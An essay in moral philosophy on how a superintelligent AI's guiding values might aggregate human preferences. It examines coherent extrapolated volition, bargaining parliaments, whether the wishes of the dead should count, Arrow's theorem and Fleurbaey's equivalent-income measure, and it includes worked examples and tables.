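*Time to think about ASI constitutions* criticizes CEV for not guaranteeing values we would endorse today. Yudkowsky would not want such a guarantee. He points out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that any good future is bound to contain something that horrifies us too. So even if people today would reject the extrapolated values, that doesn't show that the extrapolation went wrong.

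### Small steps that end far away

Armstrong doesn't trust even his own extrapolated volition. In *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, he imagines a series of future selves, each of whom changes himself in a way he considers an improvement. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more. Armstrong 2, who already values them more, makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 asks why he should value humans above animals at all. Later selves extend their concern further, eventually to rocks, and the series ends with values that Armstrong 1 would have rejected.

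Each self approves of the next, but it doesn't follow that the first approves of the last. Commenters on the post disagreed about where the series goes wrong. One thought the first step was the mistake, since Armstrong 1 doesn't really know what he is asking for, while another would forbid only the last step. Someone also pointed out that "more altruism" is not a single direction in which a person can improve.

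In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong objects to looking only for values that are consistent on reflection. Consistency is a local condition, which a set of values meets if someone who holds those values would endorse them. A person's values could therefore change by any amount before she reached a consistent set. Armstrong would rather stay close to the preferences people start with, but he doesn't give them a veto over changes, because some of their preferences rest on false beliefs.

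Staying close to a person's starting values would have prevented Armstrong's drift, but it might also have prevented a slaveholder from becoming an abolitionist, if that took many steps. In both cases, the person could endorse every step at the time. If we think one change is growth and the other corruption, we are relying on something besides the person's endorsement.

### Who decides what counts as improvement

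Arbital concedes that even terms like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden". This matters little when Fred is choosing a box, but more when the AI has to decide whether to reduce his hatred or his compassion, since each choice would produce a different Fred.

Yudkowsky replies that the AI need not rely on the programmers' idea of a good person. Most people already think compassion is better than hatred, so the AI can take that judgment from them and extrapolate it along with everything else. This is a good answer for people who have such wishes, but as Yudkowsky says, nothing in the mind of a six-month-old baby is aimed at becoming an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might produce a "super-infant", with great powers and no adult concerns. Under CEV, the baby becomes an adult if humanity as a whole would want that, so the direction of its growth comes from other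 people's values.

The programmers' values also enter when they decide which results to accept. Yudkowsky would allow them up to three tries if the first comes out badly, which he says gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Arbital describes a more elaborate procedure in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would separately extrapolate the project's contributors and let them vote yes or no on everyone's CEV. If they voted no, it would repeat the extrapolation after removing any part of anyone's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they voted no again, the AI would shut down. I doubt many people would object to removing such motives, but they would be removed because the designers care about fairness.

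### A parliament of extrapolated people

Someone still has to decide how to combine different people's extrapolated wishes. One variant of CEV borrows an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that a person torn between ethical theories could imagine a parliament where delegates for each theory bargain. In CEV's version, each extrapolated person has a delegate, who gives way on things that matter little to that person in return for things that matter a lot. According to Arbital, a small group of vegans could probably win protection for animals this way, because few other people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them. Dale and Saad also favour a parliamentary approach in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, a paper on how evolutionary explanations of our values can give us reason to change them.

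The delegates need to know what will happen if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, one of them, chosen by lottery, then becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rule rewards people who sincerely want others to suffer, and Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on the Arbital page.

Suppose 99% of people, if made dictator, would create a future worth +1 to everyone, where an empty future is worth 0. The other 1% are fanatics who want everyone else to suffer. The table shows the lottery's expected value to an ordinary person, which is also the value of the worst deal she would accept to avoid it.

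| Value of the fanatics' future to everyone else | Expected value of the lottery | Worst deal an ordinary person would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (they take everything but hurt nobody) | 0.99 | 99% of the good future |
| −10 | 0.89 | 89% of the good future |
| −100 | −0.01 | None of it |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | Some suffering |

At −100, the fanatics can demand the whole future in exchange for not hurting anyone, and everyone else does better by agreeing. How much the fanatics would get depends on how the delegates bargain, but the more cruelty they want, the weaker everyone else's position becomes.

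Cederborg's other examples involve less extreme people. Someone who wants everyone else punished might drop the demand in return for extra resources, and the more hateful he is, the more he can get. Among animal-rights activists, Todd wants animals to stop suffering, while Jeff wants meat-eaters punished. The two may sound the same in conversation, but Jeff's delegate can make a stronger threat, so a few people like Jeff could have more influence than many like Todd. The vegans in the parliament might therefore get their way because of such threats, which is a much worse reason than the one Arbital gives.

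The problem is smaller if people's utilities have limits. If the worst possible future were only as bad as the best one is good, the lottery would still be worth 0.98 and the fanatics would gain little. Cederborg doubts that the limits are this symmetric, because a very capable AI could devise harms far worse than any people can imagine.

Delegates could instead start from a world in which the AI does nothing. That removes the threat, but if every delegate has to do at least as well as in that world, there may be no plan they can all accept. One delegate may think that an AI that spares heretics is worse than no AI, while another thinks the same of an AI that punishes them.

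Cederborg suggests restricting which preferences the delegates can bring. A preference about Steve would count only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. This would exclude the fanatics' wish to torture him before the bargaining began. Russell would similarly put a thumb on the scales against malicious preferences, but Cederborg gives Steve himself a say.

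The restriction has several drawbacks. It excludes a family's wish to see a murderer punished, unless the murderer approves or the punishment is for his own good. It also requires an account of well-being. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torturing Steve will save his soul, and if learning more would not change the inquisitor's mind, the AI has to judge for itself whether the inquisitor really cares about Steve's well-being. The restriction also protects only the people counted, so it might not stop fanatics from creating new minds to punish. Cederborg calls this kind of protection necessary but far from sufficient, and accepts that an AI with it would no longer simply do what a group wants.

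### Whether this is still a preference test

Yudkowsky did not intend CEV as a way of scoring futures. In a mailing-list post of June 2004, he denied that humanity's volition was "an external thing" for an independent AI to satisfy. He thought of the AI as carrying out a decision that humanity would make. But the preference test could still use the preferences that CEV describes, and a future could then score very well while frustrating most of what anyone now wants.

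If reflection led everyone to the same values, whatever they wanted to begin with, people's actual preferences would make no difference to how a future scored. The test would rank futures exactly as an objective list of goods would, although a desire theorist could still say that the things on the list are good *because* everyone would want them. If reflection leads to different values depending on where people start, their actual preferences matter. But then someone has to decide how far to extrapolate, which wishes to exclude and how to combine the rest, and those decisions can change which future ranks first.

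Idealisation helps the test handle plain mistakes. For example, Fred wants the box with the diamond in it, and would say so as soon as he looked inside. But when an extrapolation reaches results that he would not accept even after a long explanation, the reason to trust it can no longer be that he wants them. It has to be that the method of reflection is good, which Fred's preferences alone can't establish.

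## Counting the wishes of the dead

The case for starting CEV with the living was mostly practical, since the dead can't obstruct anyone's project. That reason doesn't justify leaving them out of the preference test. A preference can be satisfied without anyone noticing, and most people die with some preferences about what happens afterwards. If a woman wanted her letters burned and her son burns them the day after her funeral, her preference is satisfied in the logician's sense, because the world is as she wanted it to be even though she is no longer alive.

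### Whether death ends a person's claim

*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2026) gives the main argument that events after a person's death can be bad for her. It begins with harms that nobody feels, such as an affair that the deceived husband never discovers. If something can be bad for him without affecting his experience, then the fact that dead people experience nothing doesn't by itself show that they can't be harmed. A desire theorist can explain both kinds of harm as unsatisfied desires. The husband wants a faithful wife and doesn't have one, and Zed, in Heathwood's example, wants to be cremated but is buried.

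Some philosophers reject the starting point because they think that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it changes her experience. Anyone who accepts the preference test has already rejected that view. A more serious objection for them is that after Zed's death there is nobody left to harm. Epicurus made the same point about death itself, arguing that death has not come while we exist and that we no longer exist once it has. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house can harm Jules, who is born there two years later, so a person need not exist when the *cause* of a harm occurs. But it does seem that he has to exist when he is worse off.

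George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg, writing separately in 1984, answered that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person who used to be alive. *How to conceive the dignity of the dead* explains that one can describe a dead woman as she is now, in her grave, or as she was before she died. For Pitcher and Feinberg, what people do after her death harms the woman as she was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), Pitcher also holds that if someone slanders her after she dies, she is worse off at exactly the times in her life when she wanted to keep her good name.

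Heathwood argues that this does not require the slander to affect the past. He compares it to the case of Mia, who smokes a cigarette and says it is her last. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette was not her last, but the later one did not cause anything to happen today. In the same way, the burial settles that Zed's wish, while he held it, was one that would never come true. James Stacey Taylor, who doubts that anyone can harm the dead, accepts that facts about the past can depend on later events in this way, but asks why this should be equally unproblematic for harm. Heathwood answers that if what harms Zed is having a wish that will fail, his case requires only the kind of dependence found in Mia's.

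Steven Luper explains posthumous harm by people's desires and places it before death. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for ruling out the time afterwards, which is that a corpse, like a bag of concrete, has no level of welfare, not even zero. But Luper has also pointed out a difficulty for his view, since people do not usually think they have got what they want until it happens. A novelist who hopes for readers in the next century would hardly say at forty that she already has them. Frugé's *Value After Death* takes the less popular view that a person can have well-being after she dies.

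Ernest Partridge objected that frustrating a desire harms a person only while she still cares about it, and the dead no longer care about anything. Desires that living people have outgrown give his objection some support. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old son who wants to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday, and thought that someone planning for the boy's lifetime good could ignore that wish. Parfit replied to objections like Partridge's that only some desires are conditional on our still having them later. The boy probably wants the ride only if he will still want it at fifty, but nobody's wish to be cremated depends on still having that wish after death.

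That separates the two cases, but Heathwood asks what we would say if the boy had insisted on the ride even if he later stopped wanting it. Skipping the ride still seems to be no loss to the man of fifty. We would also ignore the boy's wish just as readily if he had lost it through a blow to the head, so it isn't enough to say that he changed his mind and Zed did not.

The dispute over harm may matter less to the preference test than to theories of well-being, because the test ranks futures and need not imply that anybody's life went better. In *Duties to the Dead*, Stemplowska takes a similar approach in arguing that the living can reduce injustices done to people who have since died. Suppose someone steals a writer's manuscript from her publisher. Returning it removes an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, even if she has since died. Stemplowska thinks this matters out of respect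 for people, who have to decide for themselves what is valuable and much of whose choices will concern things that outlast them.

This route changes the case for the test, though. Much of the test's appeal came from the idea that getting what we want is good for us. If cremating Zed isn't good for Zed, there has to be some other reason to do it. If that reason is respect for Zed's wish, it may require much less than giving the wish full weight when adding up preferences.

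### Wishes about strangers

Many wishes have little to do with the life of the person who has them. Stemplowska sets a version of Parfit's stranger example on a train, where a passenger chats with a woman who has applied for a job. The passenger hopes she will get it, but the two never meet again. She gets the job, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the passenger's life go better. Yet if social workers mistakenly take children from a loving mother, it does seem good for her if the children find happy homes, even if she never hears of it. The passenger and the mother both want someone else to do well. For Stemplowska, the difference is that the mother has built her life and identity around her children.

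Parfit proposed counting only desires about oneself or one's life, which would include Zed's wish to be cremated but exclude the passenger's hope. Overvold's stricter rule excludes every wish about what happens after death, because those events can happen without the person existing. Stemplowska argues that some wishes that seem remote are about a person's own achievements. If a woman raised money for a forest, the forest is partly her achievement even if others plant the trees after her death, much as a violinist in an orchestra does more than play her own part. On this view, Gaudí achieved less in his life if nobody ever finishes the Sagrada Família.

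The choice among these rules matters a great deal for the long-run future. If only wishes about one's own life count, the dead have a claim over their graves, reputations and unfinished work. If every wish counts, they also have a say in how people they never imagined should worship, marry and govern themselves. Stemplowska considers also excluding wishes about other people's welfare, so that a person with many well-wishers does not count for more than anyone else. That would exclude a grandmother's hope that her grandchildren thrive but keep her hope that people will still speak her language in 500 years, even though most grandmothers would probably care more about the first.

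### What the living might owe the past

Chen (2022), in *What We Owe the Past*, brought the question to a wider audience on internet forums. He asks readers to imagine being a conservationist who leaves money to save rainforests. In 2100 the grandchildren laugh at the will and spend the money on wiping out nearly every species, sparing six they find especially cute. If the conservationist's wishes should have mattered to the grandchildren, the wishes of earlier people should matter to us, at least where we can honour them with little effort, by visiting a grave or upholding a will.

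Chen also applies this to himself. At 17 he was confirmed as a Catholic, committing himself to weekly mass for life. By 27 his relationship with the church had become more complicated, but he still went at least 95% of the time, partly so that at 37 he would take seriously the commitments he had at 27.

Several readers were not persuaded. One pointed out that the example works because the audience already sides with the conservationist. If she had loved cute animals and her grandchildren had loved biodiversity, few people would want them to obey her. Another said that his parents' last wishes mattered only if he shared their values or wanted to keep up a custom that might one day benefit him.

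A defender of Chen's position offered a smaller example, in which a friend who is out of town asks you to mow his old neighbour's lawn and will never learn whether you did. If you would do it for him while he is alive, why should it matter if he dies first? The best answer in the exchange accepts the comparison but holds that the dead can ask no more of us than they could when alive. A father who wants his daughter to give up music for accountancy has no right to her obedience, whether he is alive or dead. This limit is sensible, but it concerns what the living have to do, and a frustrated wish might still count against a future that nobody had a duty to prevent.

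Some participants preferred an argument from trade. People in the past were more likely to consider our interests if they expected us to honour theirs, and we would act differently if we expected our descendants to honour ours. This is a reason to honour the wishes of people who planned for us, but a much weaker reason to honour those of someone who never thought about later generations. It also makes the claims of the dead depend on what others gain, whereas the preference test would count that person's wishes whether or not anyone else benefits.

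### Painting a wall for Alice and Bob

None of this settles how much a dead person's wish should weigh, but Pitcher's account suggests one answer. If a wish that will never be fulfilled makes a person worse off the whole time she holds it, then holding it for forty years should count for more than holding it for a week. Bostrom reaches a similar rule by a different argument in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*.

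Alice and Bob pop into existence, live for two hours and die. Long afterwards, you have to paint a wall in a single colour. Throughout her life, Alice wanted it to be yellow. Bob wanted it to be blue during his first hour and green during his second. The three desires were equally strong and well informed, and nobody else has a preference about the colour.

If duration made no difference, each of the three colours would satisfy one desire and frustrate two, so you could pick any of them. Bostrom thinks this would be unfair to Alice, because yellow gives her everything she wanted, while blue or green gives Bob only half of what he wanted. If blue were just as good for Bob as yellow is for Alice, fulfilling both his wishes would be better still, and he could gain more than Alice merely because he changed his mind. The problem gets worse if his favourite colour drifts gradually from blue to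 green. He then has, in a sense, infinitely many desires, which would outweigh those of a thousand people like Alice.

Bostrom therefore divides each life into one-minute pieces, which he calls point-individuals, and gives equal weight to any two that are alike in every relevant way. Each minute of wanting a colour adds one unit to that colour's total. The table also shows the effect of adding Clare and then Doug, who each want the same colour as Bob at the same time.

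| Colour | Alice and Bob | With Clare | With Clare and Doug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Blue | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Green | 60 | 120 | 180 |

With only Alice and Bob, you should paint the wall yellow. With Clare there is a three-way tie, and with Doug as well, blue and green come out ahead. (Bostrom's paper prints 160 for the last case, but three people at 60 units each make 180. The ranking is the same.) The general formula is

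DSV(P) = Σ R(Pᵢ), summed over every i in I

DSV(P) is the value of P's being true that comes from satisfying desires. I is the set of all point-individuals, and R(Pᵢ) is the weight of point-individual i's desire for P, leaving duration aside. This weight depends on how strong the desire is, and perhaps on how well informed it is. In the wall example, R is 1 for every minute of wanting a colour, so the formula counts minutes.

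Only minutes of experience add to a wish's weight. Otherwise a man who wanted to be king could sleep dreamlessly for thousands of years and wake with a stronger claim than everyone who opposed him. For the same reason, a wish gains no weight while its owner is dead. A pharaoh's wish for an undisturbed tomb has the same weight now as on the day he died.

Bostrom also leans towards counting only conscious desires. If Joe's wish to visit the moon is only at the back of his mind, it doesn't count while he sleeps without dreaming, and it would be odd if it began to count when he dreamed about chess. Counting only conscious desires would considerably reduce the claims of the dead, because few people can have spent much of their lives consciously thinking about the distant future.

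### Wishes that people gave up

The duration rule has an uncomfortable result for people who change their minds late. Bostrom describes a sailor called Simbad, who had always wanted a burial at sea. In the last week of his life, while fully competent, he decided he would rather be buried beside his wife in the churchyard. If he had wanted a burial at sea for 40 years, the rule would weigh more than 2,000 weeks of that wish against one week of wanting the churchyard.

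Bostrom offers several reasons why the churchyard might still be right. Perhaps Simbad wanted a fitting end to his life all along, and only realised in his last week what that would be. His later wish may also have been better informed. Most people want the freedom to change their minds for as long as they live, and if Simbad wanted this at forty, his earlier decades count towards the churchyard too. If none of this is true, Bostrom accepts that someone who cares only about satisfying desires should bury him at sea. He suggests that this seems wrong because we can't help picturing an ordinary funeral, where one of these reasons would nearly always apply.

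He may be right about that, but the rule still favors people who never reconsider, and Simbad's last wish prevails only because of the other considerations. Stemplowska admits she does not know whether we should go by the preferences a person held last or those the person held longest.

Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* raises a similar problem that does not involve duration. Tom has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling but has recently come to favor it, though less strongly than she had opposed it. If past preferences count in proportion to their strength, Tom should keep the house, even though his sister now wants him to sell it.

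Krister Bykvist wrote his dissertation, *Changing Preferences* (1998), on these problems. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers three policies for dealing with them and finds fault with each.

One policy is never to count past preferences. The obvious justification, that only the pleasure of getting what one wants has value, would also rule out counting a living father's wish that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever knows it. Counting wishes like his is a large part of what distinguishes preference theories from hedonism.

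Another policy is to count past preferences equally with present ones. Under this policy, a world where everyone has died but the things they wanted still exist could be better than a world where people are alive and have the pleasant experiences they want. This would happen if the preferences of the dead had been strong enough.

A compromise would be to give past preferences less weight, or to count them only when they don't conflict with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no principle to justify the lower weight. And if satisfying a past preference is valuable in itself, it should still be valuable when it conflicts with a present preference.

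Another possible compromise is to count only the wishes people still had when they died. This gives the usual answers about Zed, Simbad and the house. It does less well with a woman whose dementia erased a lifelong wish in her final year, because it excludes the wish even though she never decided against it. It also doesn't solve the problem of the empty world.

### A hundred billion people

If the dead were counted, they would be the majority. Chen cites an estimate from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* that about 100 billion people have ever lived, including the 7 billion (7%) who were alive at the time of the estimate. With about 8 billion people alive now, that leaves roughly 92 billion dead, or 11.5 for every living person. Any such estimate is rough, since nobody counted people for most of human history.

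Bostrom's rule, however, depends on how long people lived, and child mortality was high everywhere until quite recently. An infant who died after a month had little time to want anything. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the dead died at an average age of 1 and the other half at an average age of 50, and that people now alive are 32 on average and will live to 75.

| What we count | The dead | The living | Ratio |
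|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 billion | 8 billion | 11.5 to 1 |
| Years lived so far | 2,346 billion | 256 billion | 9.2 to 1 |
| Years in the whole life | 2,346 billion | 600 billion | 3.9 to 1 |

If all of the dead had lived to 50, the last ratio would be 7.7 to 1, so the early deaths roughly halve it. The last row is also the closest to Bostrom's formula, which includes every moment of a person's life, even future ones. The formula also includes people not yet born, who could eventually outnumber everyone in the table. In a footnote he mentions a variant that divides the weight of a person's desire by the length of her life. That would bring the ratio back to 11.5 to 1, and would give an infant's few wants as much total weight as all the wants of someone who lived to 90.

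The dead remain a large majority on all these counts. Stemplowska does not think injustices expire with time, but still expects us to direct most of our efforts to the living, because we can do far more for them and because our knowledge of what the dead wanted fades. These are good reasons for spending most of our time and money on the living, but they do not raise the score of a future that ignores the dead, because a future can frustrate a wish that nobody remembers.

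### What the dead might ask for

Most of the dead presumably believed in gods, spirits or the power of their ancestors, and many of them prayed every day. Their religious wishes would count for a lot under Bostrom's rule because they were strong, conscious and lifelong, but they conflict. Imagine 8 living people who all want a secular future and 92 dead people, split equally among 23 religions, who each want their own religion to prevail. If we add up satisfied wishes, the secular future gets 8 and each religious future gets only 4. If we instead compare futures two at a time, and assume that the dead would all prefer someone else's religion to none, every religious future beats the secular one by 92 to 8. So even an overwhelming majority might not get its way under a rule that counts only first choices. In reality, though, many of the dead would surely have preferred no religion to the one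 their enemies practised.

The views of the dead on hierarchy are harder to guess, partly because those who left records often benefited from it. Someone in slavery surely wanted to be free, but may not have wanted a world without slaves. Chen suspects that people in the past would find modern views on gay marriage as unsympathetic as we find the obsession with cuteness. Stemplowska would not count racist projects or wants that are merely a product of injustice. This would exclude much of what the dead wanted about rank, but it relies on a judgment about justice that many of them would have rejected.

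Human extinction would frustrate more of the wishes of the dead than almost anything else could. It would end every family line, every religion that needs worshippers and every hope of being remembered. Stemplowska draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that our lives can have the meaning we think they have only if later generations carry on some of what we do. A great many of the dead wanted their descendants to live and prosper, which requires humanity to survive, though few can have consciously wished for the survival of the species itself, and some believers looked forward to the end of the world. Counting the dead therefore probably strengthens the case against extinction, but it helps much less in deciding which kind of survival would be best.

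One could object that many of these wishes rest on false beliefs. A commenter on Chen's essay describes Alex, who at 20 vows to give money every month to a charity that provides play pumps, and at 30 learns that the charity does more harm than good. At 20, Alex really wanted to make the world better, so stopping the payments would not betray that wish. By the same reasoning, a medieval farmer who wanted his descendants to say certain prayers wanted above all to save their souls. If the prayers cannot do that, his descendants can stop saying them without frustrating his deeper wish.

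The farmer would have rejected this account of what he wanted, and nobody can ask him now. If we correct the wishes of the dead until they rest only on beliefs we share, the dead will probably agree with us about most things, and counting their wishes will make little difference. But if we leave their wishes as they were, the dead may outvote us because of beliefs we think are false.

### Relativity and the boundary of the past

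A test could avoid these results by leaving out past desires, or it could count past and present desires but not those of people yet to be born. Bostrom rejects both rules because, according to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, and neither is mistaken. A rule that gives a desire more or less weight because it is "past", "present" or a person's "most recent" will therefore give different answers to different observers.

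Suppose Alice lives on a planet ten light-years away. Six months ago, by Earth's reckoning, she stopped wanting a yellow wall and began to want a blue one. A traveller passes Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, heading directly away from her. By his reckoning, the events happening on her planet now are ones we would say happened about a year ago. (The shift is the distance multiplied by his speed and divided by the square of the speed of light.) For him, Alice still wants yellow. If only her latest desire counts, he ought to help her get a yellow wall, while we ought to help her get a blue one. Bostrom thinks it bizarre that someone could escape his obligations by travelling fast enough.

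The argument works only for events whose order depends on the observer, and many events have a fixed order. If light from one event could have reached another, all observers agree on which happened first. An event's past light cone contains every event from which light could have reached it, and all observers agree on what the cone contains. So we could choose one event, such as switching on an AI that will act on people's preferences, and count every desire anyone held within that event's past light cone.

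This rule escapes Bostrom's objection. It counts past desires, leaves out future ones, and gives the same answer however fast anyone is moving. If the chosen event is the traveller's meeting with us, Alice's change of mind falls outside the cone, because light from it will not reach us for more than nine years. He and we therefore both count only her wish for yellow. On Earth the rule would hardly differ from an ordinary "now", since light travels a distance equal to the planet's diameter in less than a twentieth of a second.

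It matters that everyone uses the same event. If each decision used its own past light cone, a traveller could never lose an obligation, because the cone only grows as he travels. But he could avoid acquiring some obligations by accelerating away forever, so that light from the people concerned never reached him.

We could just as easily use the same cone to exclude the dead, by counting only people whose birth lies inside it and whose death does not. Someone at the chosen event with a perfect telescope would see exactly these people alive, and all observers would agree on who they were. Relativity therefore rules out careless definitions of "the living", but it gives us no reason to count anyone else.

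Bostrom's argument also does not strengthen the case for Simbad's earlier wish. Observers always agree about the order of events within one person's life, so they all agree that Simbad's wish for the churchyard came last. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument does not affect a rule that counts only deathbed wishes, though he doubts that anyone holds that view.

Physics can make the boundary precise, but it gives no reason to count a desire just inside it and ignore one just outside. Bostrom gives equal weight to moments of life that are alike in every relevant way, and being slightly too late for a light signal is not obviously relevant. A better reason for the boundary is that the people inside it already have their wishes, so whoever controls the future can't create more of them or choose what they want. But the rule would also fix the wishes of everyone alive when the AI started. If a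 woman changed her mind about her burial the next day, only her old wish would count.

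## Measuring welfare among people who want different things

Anyone who applies the preference test has to compare how much outcomes matter to different people, and people's choices alone don't show this. In Russell's example of the lollipop and the pinprick, Alice's behaviour shows how she ranks the two, but not how much either matters to her compared with how much it matters to anyone else.

### Arrow's theorem

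One response is to stop comparing how strongly people want things and combine only their rankings. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara rank three futures, one full of gardens, one full of cities and one left as wilderness.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Gardens | Cities | Wilderness |
| Bob | Cities | Wilderness | Gardens |
| Cara | Wilderness | Gardens | Cities |

Two of the three people prefer gardens to cities, two prefer cities to wilderness, and two prefer wilderness to gardens. Each future loses a majority vote to one of the others, so majority voting doesn't identify a best future.

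In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Take at least two people and three options, and let people rank the options in any order. No rule can then always turn their rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The rule ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, whatever they think of the rest. Arrow called this independence.
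- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers things on her own scale doesn't help if nobody can compare the scales. The utilities that Harsanyi derived from gambles therefore don't solve the problem by themselves. His theorem is consistent with Arrow's because it takes one set of preferences at a time and does not specify the weights. Choosing the weights requires comparing utilities between people.

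The impossibility disappears if we can compare different people's welfare. We can favour whoever is worst off if we can compare how well off people are, or add up gains and losses if we can compare those. Both rules meet all three conditions, provided the independence condition is relaxed so that the choice between two options can depend on people's welfare under each as well as on how they rank them.

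Another solution is to drop independence and use what people think of other options. For example, we could score each person's best available future at 1 and her worst at 0, then add up the scores. Suppose Ann prefers future A and Bob prefers future B. If only those two are available, each scores 1 and they tie. Now add future C, which Bob likes exactly as much as A, but which Ann places ten times as far below B as B is below A. Ann's scores become 1 for A, 0.91 for B and 0 for C, so B now beats A by 1.91 to 1, even though neither of them wants C. Under this rule, a technology that made new kinds of disaster possible could change which of the good futures ranked first.

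Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that dropping independence reintroduces comparisons between people. The rule in this example treats the gap between Ann's worst and best futures as equal to the gap between Bob's. That might be a fair way to treat them, but we don't learn from their choices that the gaps are equal.

Baccelli also describes a rule that multiplies people's utilities, which keeps independence and needs no common unit. Suppose future A gives three people utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and future B gives each of them 0.6. The products are 0.081 and 0.216, so the rule ranks B higher. Multiplying all of the third person's utilities by 1,000 would multiply both products by 1,000, so B would still rank higher. But the rule needs a true zero for each person, such as a life with no welfare in it, and someone has to decide where that zero is.

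### How equivalent income works

The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, defends a measure that compares people by using more of what each of them prefers. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with reference conditions such as full health, she would find exactly as good as her actual situation. When health is the only other thing that matters, this is

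y* = y − WTP

where y is her actual income and WTP is her willingness to pay for full health, the most she would give up to have it.

Ann and Bob each earn 30,000 and have the same illness. Ann would give up 10,000 for full health, and Bob would give up 3,000.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Would give up for full health | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Equivalent income | 20,000 | 27,000 |
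| Equivalent income after paying 5,000 for a cure | 25,000 | 25,000 |

A single index of income and health would treat Ann and Bob alike. It might subtract 6,500 from the income of anyone with this illness, which gives both 23,500. If a cure cost 5,000, the index would rise to 25,000 for each, so a government following it would make both buy the cure. Ann would be glad, since her equivalent income would rise by 5,000. Bob would rather have kept the money and the illness, and his equivalent income would fall by 2,000.

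The comparison between Ann and Bob rests on the ethical claim that we can compare healthy people by their incomes alone. When economists discuss inequality among healthy people, they don't first ask how much each person enjoys being healthy. Ann considers her life as good as being healthy with an income of 20,000, and Bob considers his as good as being healthy with 27,000, so Ann is worse off. The measure avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping its independence condition, because it uses Ann's view of a healthy life that may not be among the options.

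Equivalent income can also disagree with how satisfied people feel. Suppose Ann and Cara have the same preferences, and both would rather have Ann's life than Cara's. Ann may still be less satisfied, perhaps because she used to have an even better life. Ranking them by satisfaction would then put Cara ahead, even though both women prefer Ann's life. Equivalent income always puts Ann ahead in such a case. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* compares satisfaction, spending and equivalent income in Russian data from 1995 to 2003, and finds that which groups count as the worst off depends on the measure.

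To judge a whole society, Fleurbaey and his co-authors often use a formula that gives extra weight to people with low equivalent incomes:

W = (1/(1 − ρ)) × Σ (y*ᵢ)^(1 − ρ)

The number ρ sets how much priority the worse off get, and choosing it is a value judgment. At ρ = 0 the formula adds up equivalent incomes. At ρ = 3, a small gain in Ann's equivalent income counts about 2.5 times as much as the same gain in Bob's. Giving priority to the worse off answers the common complaint that willingness to pay favours the rich because they can afford to pay more.

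### Objections to the measure

The ranking depends on the reference conditions. If we used Ann and Bob's actual illness as the reference, both would have an equivalent income of 30,000. If we instead used a much more severe illness, Ann might need an extra 25,000 to put up with it and Bob only 4,000. Ann's equivalent income would then be 55,000 and Bob's 34,000, so she would be better off than Bob.

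Fleurbaey replies that the reference should be a condition in which it seems reasonable to compare people by income alone. Full health fits this description well, but he admits that the right reference is hard to define for social status and public goods. It may become hard to define for health too. If medicine could keep people alive for a thousand years and we made that the reference, anyone today who badly wanted a longer life would count as extremely poor.

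The measure also conflicts with what economists call dominance, the rule that someone who has more of everything is better off. Suppose Ann earned 31,000 and had a slightly milder illness than Bob, but would give up 9,000 to be cured. Her equivalent income would be 22,000, below Bob's 27,000, although she is richer and healthier than he is.

Fleurbaey shows that any measure that respects people's preferences about their own lives runs into this conflict if their preferences differ. In a simple version, Ann earns 30,000 as before and Bob earns 29,000, with the same illness and the same willingness to give up 3,000.

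1. Ann is better off than Bob, because she has more money and the same health.
2. Bob finds his situation exactly as good as being healthy on 26,000.
3. Bob, healthy on 26,000, would be better off than Ann, healthy on 20,000.
4. Ann finds being healthy on 20,000 exactly as good as her actual situation.

It follows that Ann is better off than herself, which is impossible. (This version assumes that having more of one thing and no less of another makes someone better off. If dominance requires having more of everything, slightly different numbers give the same contradiction.) Fleurbaey keeps the respect for preferences and applies dominance only to people already in the reference conditions. This is a good answer to anyone proposing a rival preference measure, since the rival has the same problem. But an objective list theorist can keep dominance and say someone richer and healthier than Bob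 is better off than he is, however much she minds her illness.

Another objection is that the measure can favour taking money from a poorer person to give to a richer one. In one of Fleurbaey's examples, two people in fair health have incomes of 100 and 200 and equivalent incomes of 80 and 150. Moving 10 from the poorer to the richer changes their equivalent incomes to 75 and 190. The richer person's equivalent income rises by 40 because he now cares less about his health problems. By the formula above, the transfer is an improvement at ρ = 2 but not at ρ = 3. Only absolute priority for the worst off rules out every such case. Fleurbaey thinks some of these transfers may be defensible, since we might accept a change in two healthy people's incomes from 80 and 150 to 75 and 190.

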